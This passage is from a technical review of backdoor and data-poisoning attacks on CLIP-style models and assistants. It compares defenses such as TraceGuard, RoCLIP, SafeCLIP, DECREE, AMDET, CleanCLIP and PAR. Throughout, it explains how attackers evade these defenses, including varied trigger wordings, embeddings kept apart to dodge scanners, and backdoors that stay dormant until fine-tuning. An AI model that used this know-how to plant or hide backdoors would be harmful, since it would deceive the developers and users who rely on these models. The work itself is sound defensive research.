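| Patch backdoor | 97.4% / 4.6% | 98.4% / 31.0% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.5% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 0% / 0% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% / 4.9% | 89.7% / 31.0% | 6.3% / 4.9% | 100% / 4.7% |
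| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 50.0% / 5.0% | 100% / 7.4% |
| CBV | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 12.8% / 4.9% | 90.0% / 5.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 7.4% / 3.8% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

After training on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attack success rate (or an equivalent measure) was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. Discarding less data does not explain why the other approaches failed. When the researchers randomly removed as many pairs from the BadCLIP++ data as TraceGuard had, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

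The outlier detector did surprisingly badly. On the patch backdoor, it was no better than choosing pairs at random, although Huang and colleagues found such backdoors easy to detect. The most important difference between the two papers' tests may be the encoder. Huang and colleagues took embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data. Li and colleagues, who were comparing filters for use before training, don't specify which encoder they gave the detector. If it was a public CLIP model, a small patch would hardly have changed the images' embeddings. Bansal and colleagues found that a trigger changed an image's embedding far more in a backdoored model than in a clean one.

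The amount of poison also differed. The patch test by Li and colleagues had about 500 poisoned pairs among 100,000 (0.5%), 50 times the 0.01% at which CLIP backdoors can work on CC3M. With more poison, each poisoned pair can have more poisoned neighbors, which makes a test for sparse neighborhoods less effective. Many of the 19 attacks also did not target contrastive training, for which the detector was designed. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that a developer can't run the detector on any convenient set of embeddings and expect it to work.

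### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard removed 91.3% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate was 94.0% with filtering and 93.1% without it. The published percentages imply that about 80 of 900 poisoned pairs remained. Yao and colleagues planted text-triggered backdoors with a similar number, 50 to 100 pairs, in a dataset ten times larger, so it is not surprising that the remaining pairs were enough.

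In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean ones. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they removed every poisoned pair. The success rate does not depend only on how many poisoned pairs remain. Similarity filtering and VDC each left slightly fewer than 60, but similarity filtering roughly halved the success rate, while VDC had no effect.

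TraceGuard has a different weakness against BadCLIP++, which it detects inconsistently. In the main test, it found all of the poison at a poisoning rate of about 0.3% (300 pairs). In a separate test of poisoning rates, it found none at any of the four nonzero rates below 5%, despite discarding 10% of the data each time. The paper does not reconcile these results. The failures below 5% are serious because an attacker on the web would probably control far less of the data than that. Other tests also suggest that the 100% result is fragile. Replacing the CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder with the closely related ViT-B/16 lowered the share caught to 1%, and when the dataset contained poison from four attacks at once, TraceGuard caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ pairs.

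TraceGuard also removes pairs from datasets that contain no poison. It discarded between 5% and 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. It removed 41.4% of the mixture's CC3M pairs but only 5.7% of the pairs from one part of COCO. This happens partly because the method removes a small share of the data even when it finds no clear group of suspects, so a developer can't tell from a 5% loss whether there was an attack.

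Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it. For Text-Guided Backdoor, spreading two alternative wordings across the poisoned pairs cut the share TraceGuard caught from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Using up to eight wordings did not affect how well it detected BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav. Changing the images as well hid some of the poison from those two, but it also made the attacks much less effective. BadCLIP++'s success rate fell from 87.4% to below 10% even before filtering. This fits the theory that poison needs a common pattern to be effective, but the Text-Guided Backdoor result shows that TraceGuard cannot always find the pattern.

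### The same rates in a billion pairs

Suppose a web dataset has a billion pairs, 100,000 of them (0.01%) poisoned, and TraceGuard matches its average performance over the 19 attacks. It would remove 98,400 poisoned pairs and leave 1,600. It would also remove 5.4% of the clean pairs, about 54 million. Only one in 550 discarded pairs would be poisoned, so nobody could check the discards by hand to find the attack.

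Losing 54 million clean pairs may be acceptable, because curators already discard most of what they collect. The loss could still do harm if most of the discarded pairs came from one source, as in the mixed dataset, or showed subjects that appear in few other pictures.

The danger from the remaining 1,600 pairs depends partly on how the attacker divided the poison. If all of it served one attack, 1,600 would exceed both the 1,000 replaced images per label that were often enough in Carlini and colleagues' test on LAION-400M and the 300 patched images that backdoored a model trained on CC3M. If the attacker had spread the poison over 100 targets, only about 16 pairs would remain for each, though three were sometimes enough for targeted poisoning in CC3M. These comparisons assume that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the training data, which is plausible but unproven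 at this scale. The remaining pairs would also be the ones the filter was least able to distinguish from clean data, and they might be more or less effective than the rest.

The averages may not hold for a billion pairs. They come mostly from data with a much higher share of poison, and the largest dataset tested had only 591,753 examples. Processing it took three to four hours, depending on the encoder, on a system with Nvidia H100 graphics cards. If the time grew in proportion to the data, a billion pairs would take seven to nine months on the same equipment. Developers of large models could use many more machines, and the time for some steps grew more slowly than the data in the tests. The outlier detector is much faster. It took 15 minutes on CC3M, so at the same rate a billion pairs would take about three and a half days on four cards. However, it can run only after a model has been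 trained on all the suspect pairs.

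## Training methods that limit the effect of poison

Even a good filter misses some poisoned pairs, and in contrastive training a few can be enough for an attack to succeed. Some defenses therefore keep the suspect dataset and change how the model learns from it. Most of them rely on the poor initial match between image and caption in dirty-label pairs, such as a dog photo with a caption about basketball.

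### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, present RoCLIP, which at intervals gives each image a caption from another pair. It keeps a pool P of recent captions, equal in number to 2% of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it ignores the caption that came with image j and uses the closest one in the pool:

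$$nn(j)=\arg\min_{p\in P}\|z^I_j-z^T_p\|,$$

where $z^I_j$ is the embedding of the image and $z^T_p$ that of a caption. The other passes use the normal CLIP loss. A clean dog photo usually gets another caption about a dog, so it loses little. The poisoned dog photo also tends to get a caption that has nothing to do with basketball, which interrupts the link that its own captions are building. RoCLIP also augments the data, which means randomly cropping and recoloring images and swapping or deleting words in captions.

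RoCLIP was tested by training a ResNet-50 CLIP on 1 million CC3M image-caption pairs. Sixteen images were targeted with 50 poisoned captions each (0.005% of the data per image). The model gave the attacker's label to 15 of the 16 images (93.75%) after normal training and to two (12.5%) after training with RoCLIP. RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack using 150 patched images (0.015% of the data) from 78% to 0%. It increased training time by about 6%.

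With RoCLIP, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, although the paper says that the method does not harm performance. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, and a smaller experiment suggests that augmentation caused this increase. That experiment used 100,000 image-caption pairs, including 15 for targeted poisoning (0.015%) and 90 for a backdoor (0.09%).

| Training | Targeted ASR | Backdoor ASR | Linear probe on CIFAR-10 |
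|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone stopped nearly all of the backdoor attack and improved the model's accuracy. Adding the pool stopped the rest of the targeted attack but lost about half of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy falls further when the defense must withstand stronger attacks. To withstand poisoning rates of up to 1% (10,000 captions), RoCLIP had to use the pool on every second pass, and its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for normal training.

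RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a clean-label backdoor from 97.3% to 0%, with 512 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 (0.512%). The caption pool is unlikely to explain this, because a patched picture of a banana would get another caption about bananas. Cropping probably contributed more, since it can cut off or move a trigger.

### SafeCLIP: keeping images and captions apart at first

RoCLIP still trains on the poisoned pairs in most passes. The same team's next method, SafeCLIP, tries to keep them out of the CLIP loss altogether. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) reports that at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a single pass of normal training made poisoned pairs look as well matched as clean ones. A developer therefore can't train normally at first and later remove the poison by discarding pairs that still match poorly.

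SafeCLIP begins with a warm-up of five passes in which images and captions never meet. The image encoder learns only to give similar images similar embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for captions. For item i, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,NN(z_i)\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\,NN(z_i)\cdot z_k^{+}/\tau}},$$

where $z_i^+$ is the embedding of a randomly altered copy of the item and $NN(z_i)$ is the item's nearest neighbor in a pool. Using a neighbor keeps many copies of one poisoned image, or many images with the same patch, from forming a tight cluster of their own. The dog photo settles among other dogs, and its false captions settle among captions about basketball.

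The researchers then train the model for one pass with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as dog photos and dog captions, but is too weak to teach the model exceptions. In one test, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs were classified as safe after one pass, compared with 12.28% with no pass and 6.8% after two.

SafeCLIP then fits two bell curves to the image-text similarities of all the pairs. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90%, and as risky otherwise. The rest of training minimizes

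$$L_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe pairs})+L_{\text{unimodal}}(\text{risky pairs}),$$

so the model still learns from risky images and captions, but separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset. A poisoned pair that slipped in can drop out again.

SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% when a ResNet-50 was trained on all of CC3M with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned (about 1,500). It also reduced the success rates of four kinds of backdoor, which used about 1,500 to 4,500 poisoned pairs (0.05% to 0.15%), from between 58.3% and 100% to at most 0.3%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2% with SafeCLIP and 19.4% with normal training. RoCLIP reached only 5.8%, but the researchers trained it for 24 passes over the data and the other models for 48, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

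SafeCLIP lengthened training by about 30%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up.

### Matching regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare a whole image with a whole caption. Two other methods look at the parts.

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model, Vicuna, to list visual features expected in an image of the caption's subject, which for a boat might be sails, a propeller and water. Training links these features to the image regions they match and penalizes the encoder's attention to regions that match none of them. It also multiplies each pair's contrastive loss by a weight $\lambda_i$, which is higher when the image's regions match the features well. A patched dog photo with a caption about a boat shows no sails, so the pair gets a lower weight, and the encoder learns to ignore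 the patch.

They trained on COCO and Flickr30k with 0.01% of the data poisoned, which would be 59 of COCO's roughly 590,000 pairs. On COCO, patched images retrieved a caption of the attacker's class as the top result 90.66% of the time without the defense and 0.9% with it. For two fainter triggers, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on ordinary retrieval mostly stayed within a few points of the undefended model's. The largest loss was on Flickr30k, after poisoning that confused two pairs of classes. The right caption appeared in the top ten 68.1% of the time without the defense and 62.1% with it.

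These tests gave Semantic Shield two advantages that a web-scale developer may not have. The image encoder had already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognize many objects from the start, and the features for COCO came from the dataset's 80 labeled categories. The paper describes the added overhead as very small but gives no figure. For unlabeled web data, the language model would have to process every caption. Ishmam and Thomas also expect trouble with charts and abstract text, which may have no clear visual features to list.

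Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, present OTCCLIP. It keeps RoCLIP's pool but compares captions with the image piece by piece. Let $C_{uv}$ be 1 minus the similarity between image region u and caption token v. OTCCLIP looks for the cheapest way to assign regions to tokens,

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\;\;\sum_u T_{uv}=q_v.$$

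This is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Each region u must send a fixed amount $k_u$, and each token v must receive a fixed amount $q_v$. A caption about a dog with a red ball is therefore a worse match when the picture contains no ball, even if the dog matches perfectly. The method pairs the image with the best-matching caption in the pool, and further losses align the regions and tokens more closely.

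With a ResNet-50 and 1 million CC3M pairs, OTCCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this attack as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. On COCO, 6.25% of the targeted attacks still worked. OTCCLIP also cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks on CC3M, with 5,000 poisoned pairs (0.5% of the data), to at most 0.3%.

OTCCLIP reached 10.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 9.6% for normal training. Longer training may explain the gain, because OTCCLIP had 32 passes over the data, while the 9.6% matches a figure in the RoCLIP paper that comes from 24. The OTCCLIP paper gives no figure for the added computing time, but warns that it could limit large-scale use. OTCCLIP compares every image with all 10,000 captions in the pool, so matching a million images once means solving ten billion small transport problems.

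### Later tests of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

In other experiments, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were much less reliable. The table gives success rates for targeted poisoning of ResNet-50 models trained on 1 million CC3M pairs.

| Test | Poison | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 pairs per image (0.005%) | 93.75% | 12.5% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | 500 pairs (0.05%) | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
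| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 500 or 5,000 pairs (0.05% or 0.5%) | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| Yao and colleagues, 2025, existing captions | 35 pairs per image (0.0035%) | 62.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, 2025, ToxicTextCLIP captions | 35 pairs per image (0.0035%) | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |

ToxicTextCLIP's selected and rewritten captions clearly weaken both defenses, but RoCLIP did badly even against ordinary captions. Differences between the setups could have affected the results. Yao and colleagues trained the defended models for only 10 passes, which gives SafeCLIP little time to enlarge its safe set but also exposes the model to the poison less often. (Their 64.2% is probably a misprint, since no whole number of the 24 target images gives that rate.) Zhang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and may have tuned them less carefully. RoCLIP's protection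 apparently depends heavily on the details of training.

RoCLIP also weakened ToxicTextCLIP's one-word trigger much more than its sentence trigger. The share of triggered queries that returned the attacker's class as the top result fell from 92.7% to 48.2% for the word, but only from 98.7% to 91.2% for the sentence. This may be because RoCLIP's random deletions can remove a single word but will rarely remove a whole sentence.

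The worst result for RoCLIP comes from Li and colleagues, who compared it with TraceGuard against Yang, He and colleagues' 2023 attack on image search. On COCO, RoCLIP lowered the attack's success by 20.8 points but also lowered clean performance by 59.0 points. TraceGuard lowered the attack's success by nearly as much, 19.8 points, and clean performance by only 0.5 points. The attack may have succeeded less often against RoCLIP simply because the model performed so much worse overall.

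### Defenses for assistants

A vision-language assistant learns to write a response, so its developer can't simply use the response from another example. Two defenses from 2025, BYE and RobustIT, protect fine-tuning instead.

BYE uses the developer's own training run to find poison. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer fine-tunes the assistant on the suspect data, then clusters the examples by the entropy of the attention between text and image. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to image region i, the entropy is

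$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i.$$

Attention spread evenly over 100 regions has an entropy of about 4.6, and attention on a single region has an entropy of 0. A small patch that determines the answer could draw most of the attention, giving the examples that contain it unusually low entropy. The developer can then remove the suspicious cluster and retrain.

This assumes that poisoned examples leave a distinctive attention pattern and that the model learns the backdoor in the first run. The first assumption is doubtful for a faint picture blended over the whole image, for a trigger in the text, and for Shadowcast, which has no trigger. The second could fail when the model learns the backdoor slowly, as with the noise patch in *BackdoorVLM*.

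RobustIT does not try to identify poisoned examples. It relies on regularization, which in general means adding a penalty to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{response}}+\beta R,$$

where R measures something the developer wants to discourage and β sets how strongly. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but the penalty must hurt the attack more than it hurts ordinary learning.

The one available comparison suggests that it is hard to stop the attack without losing clean accuracy. Against MP-Nav's poison, RobustIT cut the attack success rate from 94.3% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 51.5%. Part of that loss was probably unavoidable, as with Shadowcast's poison. Clean accuracy was only 71.2% even when Li and colleagues used their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to choose what to remove. RobustIT's clean accuracy was about 20 points lower than that.

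### From a few million pairs to billions

The experiments on contrastive models used at most 3 million pairs, and the resulting models are weak. Without any defense, they classified 9.6% of ImageNet correctly after training on 1 million pairs and 19.4% after 3 million, while OpenAI's best original CLIP reached 76.2%. A defense that lowers accuracy only slightly in a model that scores 10% could lower it much more in one that has learned finer distinctions, because a borrowed caption may name the wrong breed of dog or model of car.

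Caption pools also become harder to search as the dataset grows. At 2% of the data, RoCLIP's pool for a billion pairs would hold 20 million captions, and the training code would have to search it for every image. A smaller pool takes less compute to search but contains fewer suitable captions for unusual pictures. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 pairs, shrinking the pool from 20% of the data to 0.2% kept the attack success rate at 0% but lowered linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.9% to 64.5%.

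The methods are also designed for training with many passes through the data. SafeCLIP's six preliminary passes are a small share of a run of 48, but a developer who planned only one pass would need seven. RoCLIP can't switch captions on every third pass if there is only one. A developer could alternate between batches instead, but the papers report no tests of this.

SafeCLIP does have some evidence on scale. Yang and colleagues ran its warm-up on three dataset sizes, each with 0.05% poison.

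| Training pairs | Share that SafeCLIP judged safe | Poisoning rate in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 0.00176% |
| 1 million | 11.38% | 0.000375% |
| 3 million | 17.79% | 0.000606% |

The SafeCLIP paper concludes that its method can protect training on large datasets. The safe set grew with the dataset, but its poisoning rate stopped falling after the dataset reached 1 million pairs. If the rates measured at 3 million pairs held at a billion, the safe set would start with 178 million pairs, about 1,080 of them poisoned, roughly as many as Carlini and colleagues used for each label on LAION-400M. An attacker would have to plant 500,000 pairs to match the full dataset's poisoning rate in the experiments, and a smaller attack would presumably leave fewer in the safe set. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share, a defense has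 to become stricter as the dataset grows, and these experiments don't show that SafeCLIP does.

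## Inspecting and repairing trained models

Most people who use CLIP, or a model built on it, download the trained weights, so they can't filter the training data or retrain the model. They can still examine the weights for signs of a backdoor, fine-tune the model to weaken one, or screen each input when the model is in use.

### Recovering a trigger from an image encoder

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents DECREE, a scanner that tries to rebuild a backdoor's trigger by optimization. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder produces very similar embeddings for different images when they contain the trigger. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 random images raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

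Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse check, for each of a classifier's labels, whether adding a small patch to any image makes the classifier choose that label. An encoder has no labels, and scanning a classifier built on top of it is unreliable. When Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on the same backdoored encoder, two older scanners flagged only the one whose labels included the attacker's target.

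DECREE therefore searches for a patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder, whatever they come to resemble. It adjusts a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,t}\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99,\qquad x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t.$$

Here f is the encoder, x′ is an image with the patch, N is the number of images in a batch, and $\|m\|_1$ measures the size of the patch. A backdoored encoder has a region where triggered images cluster, so a small patch is enough to reach it. A clean encoder has no such region, so the patch has to cover much more of the image. DECREE reports a backdoor if the patch's size is below 10% of the maximum. The search uses about 1,000 images, which don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

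DECREE found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and raised two false alarms on 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, which made up most of the test. DECREE found 69 of the 72 backdoored CLIP encoders. The three it missed had captions as the attacker's target, as in Carlini and Terzis's attack. It may have missed them because triggered images cluster less tightly around many captions than around one picture.

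These backdoors were all strong, because Feng and colleagues included an encoder only if its attack success rate was at least 99% or, for caption targets, its backdoor z-score was above 2.5. In further tests, DECREE missed an attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time and one whose trigger covered the whole image. An attacker who controls training can also evade it by keeping triggered images apart in embedding space, but this lowered the attack success rate from above 99% to about 70%.

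### Triggers in the text encoder

DECREE can't search for words because words are discrete, so there is no gradient from one to the next. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ possible triggers of length $k$. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) avoids this problem with AMDET, which optimizes an embedding instead of a word.

They found that when a prompt contains a trigger, the text encoder's outputs for all its tokens become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The trigger draws most of the attention, so every token's output takes on its meaning. AMDET inserts an adjustable embedding v at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and minimizes

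$$-A(v)+\lambda\cos\big(f(P),f(P_v)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(f(P_v),f_{\text{ref}}(P_v)\big),$$

summed over the prompts. P is a prompt, $P_v$ is the same prompt with v inserted, and A is the similarity among its tokens' outputs. The second term rewards a change in the prompt's meaning. The third rewards a difference from a reference model, such as OpenAI's official CLIP, that the user assumes is clean.

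This search also succeeds on some clean models, including OpenAI's text encoder, so AMDET checks how the loss changes around v. The loss surface tends to be a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor and is more irregular around an accidental weakness.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders from CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP. It detected 88.9% of the backdoored ones, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct on average. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card. On SigLIP, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

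About 88% of AMDET's alarms on CLIP were correct. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, this implies false alarms on roughly 13% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one in 100 downloaded encoders had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 15 would be real. The false-alarm rate may be higher, because only 76% of alarms on CLIP were correct in the paper's tests of individual settings. The reference model is also essential, because AMDET found no backdoors without the third term.

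### One class at a time

Some companies pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own categories by prompt tuning. This method leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network to supply the words around each class name. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network, where a scan of the encoders would not find it.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, scan the complete classifier instead. For each candidate class c, their method looks for a faint pattern δ that moves unrelated images into that class:

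$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

D is a set of 1,000 unlabeled images and $s_c$ is the similarity between an image and class c. CLIP-Inspector reports a backdoor if one class is much easier to reach than the others. This comparison probably reduces false alarms from accidental weaknesses, because if a model is generally sensitive to small changes, many classes should be easy to reach.

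The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models, with one false alarm among 10 clean models and two misses among 40 backdoored ones. All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes CLIP distinguished poorly. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100 graphics card, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse. In every test, the list of 50 candidates included the attacker's target. A user of a general-purpose model has no such list, and at the same speed, scanning ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take most of a day.

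### Why a scanner needs an assumption

An optimizer can find trigger-like patterns even in models that nobody attacked. Examples include Huang and colleagues' birthday-cake trigger and the embedding in OpenAI's text encoder. A scanner therefore has to rely on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from accidental ones.

DECREE assumes the trigger is a small patch that works on every image. AMDET assumes it is a fixed piece of text that works in every prompt, and also needs a clean reference model. CLIP-Inspector can find several kinds of image trigger but needs the target's name. Jindal and colleagues have not tested CLIP-Inspector on triggers that depend on an image's meaning. A backdoor such as BadSem, which activates when the question contradicts the picture, has no fixed pattern for any of these methods to recover.

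### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

An attacker who controls training can also make a backdoor inactive during the scan. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) first trains an encoder on both the backdoor and the task the victim is expected to use it for, then trains the encoder to ignore the trigger. The backdoor returns when the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for that task.

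In one test, the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify satellite photos. The attack success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.05% afterwards. DECREE flagged none of the five hidden or five fine-tuned models, which is unsurprising because the trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models but identified the wrong class.

Repair could also be temporary. MIMIC, which retrains the model with a cleaner encoder as a guide, cut the attack success rate to below 4%, but another round of clean fine-tuning raised it to between 7% and 47%. A user who checks a model only before adapting it, or only right after repairing it, could miss the increase.

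The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly well. When Jin and colleagues prepared the attack with photos of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the attack changed only 0.04% of predictions to the target. CLIP-Inspector, after some adaptation, also detected the backdoors in all five CLIP models they gave it. Its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%.

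### CleanCLIP

A user who can't identify a trigger can try to weaken any backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning did little against patch-triggered backdoors planted during pretraining. Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CC3M with 1,500 patched images (0.05% of the data). Fine-tuning it on 100,000 clean pairs lowered the attack success rate only from 99.94% to 99.8%.

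Their repair method, CleanCLIP, adds a loss within each medium. An image has to match an altered copy of itself better than it matches copies of other images, and a caption likewise:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{\lambda_2}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot\tilde I_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_j\cdot\tilde I_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{T_j\cdot\tilde T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{T_j\cdot\tilde T_k/\tau}}\right].$$

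$I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of image j and its caption, and the tilde marks an altered copy. Alterations include strongly changing an image's color and shape, and swapping or deleting words in a caption. Because the added loss never compares an image with a caption, it can reorganize the image embeddings without preserving the link between the trigger and "banana".

Both parts of the loss are necessary. The added loss alone cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.06% to 13.05% because the model also lost some of the true links between images and text. With both parts, the attack success rate was 10.46% and accuracy was 18.10%. CleanCLIP also lowered the success rate of attacks that used a blended pattern (from 99.45% to 9.8%), a slight warp (from 99.17% to 0.1%), and a clean-label patch (from 83.58% to 11.08%).

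The patch attack's success rate depended heavily on the amount of clean data, and also on its source. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the attack still succeeded 50.32% of the time. With 100,000 pairs from COCO instead of CC3M, it succeeded 29.31% of the time, and accuracy fell to about 15%.

Someone who needs only an image classifier can take the simpler option of fine-tuning the image encoder on labeled photos. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet photos, the trigger patch stopped working completely. The resulting model classifies images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes but is no longer a general image-text model.

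The same added loss helps much less during pretraining on poisoned data, where the patch still succeeded 90.72% of the time. Verma and colleagues later found that CleanCLIP's success depends on the original pretraining objective. A user who downloads a model may not know that objective.

### Stripes, and a stronger push

CleanCLIP doesn't require the user to know the trigger, but its image alterations make it better at removing some triggers than others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) argue in *Perturb and Recover* that strong distortions resemble random noise, a common trigger in research, and so teach the model to ignore it. After CleanCLIP, a small patch of noise still worked as a trigger 14.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they filled the patch with colored stripes instead. Giving CleanCLIP's added loss more weight did not help. When they included stripes among the alterations,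 CleanCLIP removed a faint striped overlay but still failed against a text watermark.

Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), pushes the whole model away from its poisoned state instead of guessing what the trigger looks like. For a batch of B clean images, it measures how far their embeddings have moved,

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^{B}\|f(x_n)-f_P(x_n)\|^2,$$

where $f_P$ is the frozen poisoned encoder. It does the same for captions. Training minimizes the usual CLIP loss minus the average of the two distances, but each distance counts only until it reaches a threshold of 2.15. After that, the CLIP loss alone rebuilds the match between images and text.

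For embeddings of length 1, a squared distance of 2 means a right angle, so PAR's threshold is high enough to turn the embeddings slightly more than 90 degrees from their original directions. A search index computed with the old model would become useless, and an assistant built on the old encoder would probably need retraining.

The table compares repairs by the clean data they used and what they achieved. For the CleanCLIP and PAR rows, Singh and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP and planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned (0.5%). For BadCLIP, they instead used a model supplied by its authors. The last row averages results over five attacks and ten small classification tasks. Most of those attacks poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning images.

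| Repair | Model and trigger | Clean data | ASR before / after | Clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, noise patch | 250,000 pairs | 99.2% / 14.5% | 57.5% / 53.0% |
| CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, striped patch | 250,000 pairs | 99.8% / 62.3% | 57.6% / 53.0% |
| CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 250,000 pairs | 98.8% / 40.1% | 58.6% / 53.8% |
| PAR | ResNet-50, noise patch | 250,000 pairs | 99.2% / 6.3% | 57.5% / 53.3% |
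| PAR | ResNet-50, striped patch | 250,000 pairs | 99.8% / 42.4% | 57.6% / 53.0% |
| PAR | ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 250,000 pairs | 98.8% / 30.4% | 58.6% / 53.4% |
| PAR | ViT-B/32, striped patch | 500,000 generated pairs | 99.1% / 3.7% | 59.8% / 48.0% |
| CLIP-Inspector | Prompt-tuned ViT-B/16, average | Small labeled set | 84.4% / 6.1% | 80.6% / 80.8% |

PAR removes more of the backdoor than CleanCLIP and lowers accuracy by about the same amount, but a backdoor that works 30% or 42% of the time is still useful to an attacker. Generated images avoid the need to find a quarter of a million pairs that are certainly clean. They also removed more of the backdoor, but accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

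CleanCLIP worked much better against BadCLIP here than in Liang and colleagues' tests, where the attack still succeeded 89.60% of the time. The difference may be partly because Liang and colleagues used 100,000 clean pairs instead of 250,000. Neither result is much evidence about BadCLIP++, which mostly survived CleanCLIP even when the attacker controlled only the data.

CLIP-Inspector's repair loses no accuracy because it uses the trigger it has recovered. It adds that pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them for a few steps. If the recovered pattern is wrong, the repair trains the model to ignore a harmless pattern. InverTune (2026), which Li and colleagues describe as combining trigger recovery with selective fine-tuning, presumably has the same weakness.

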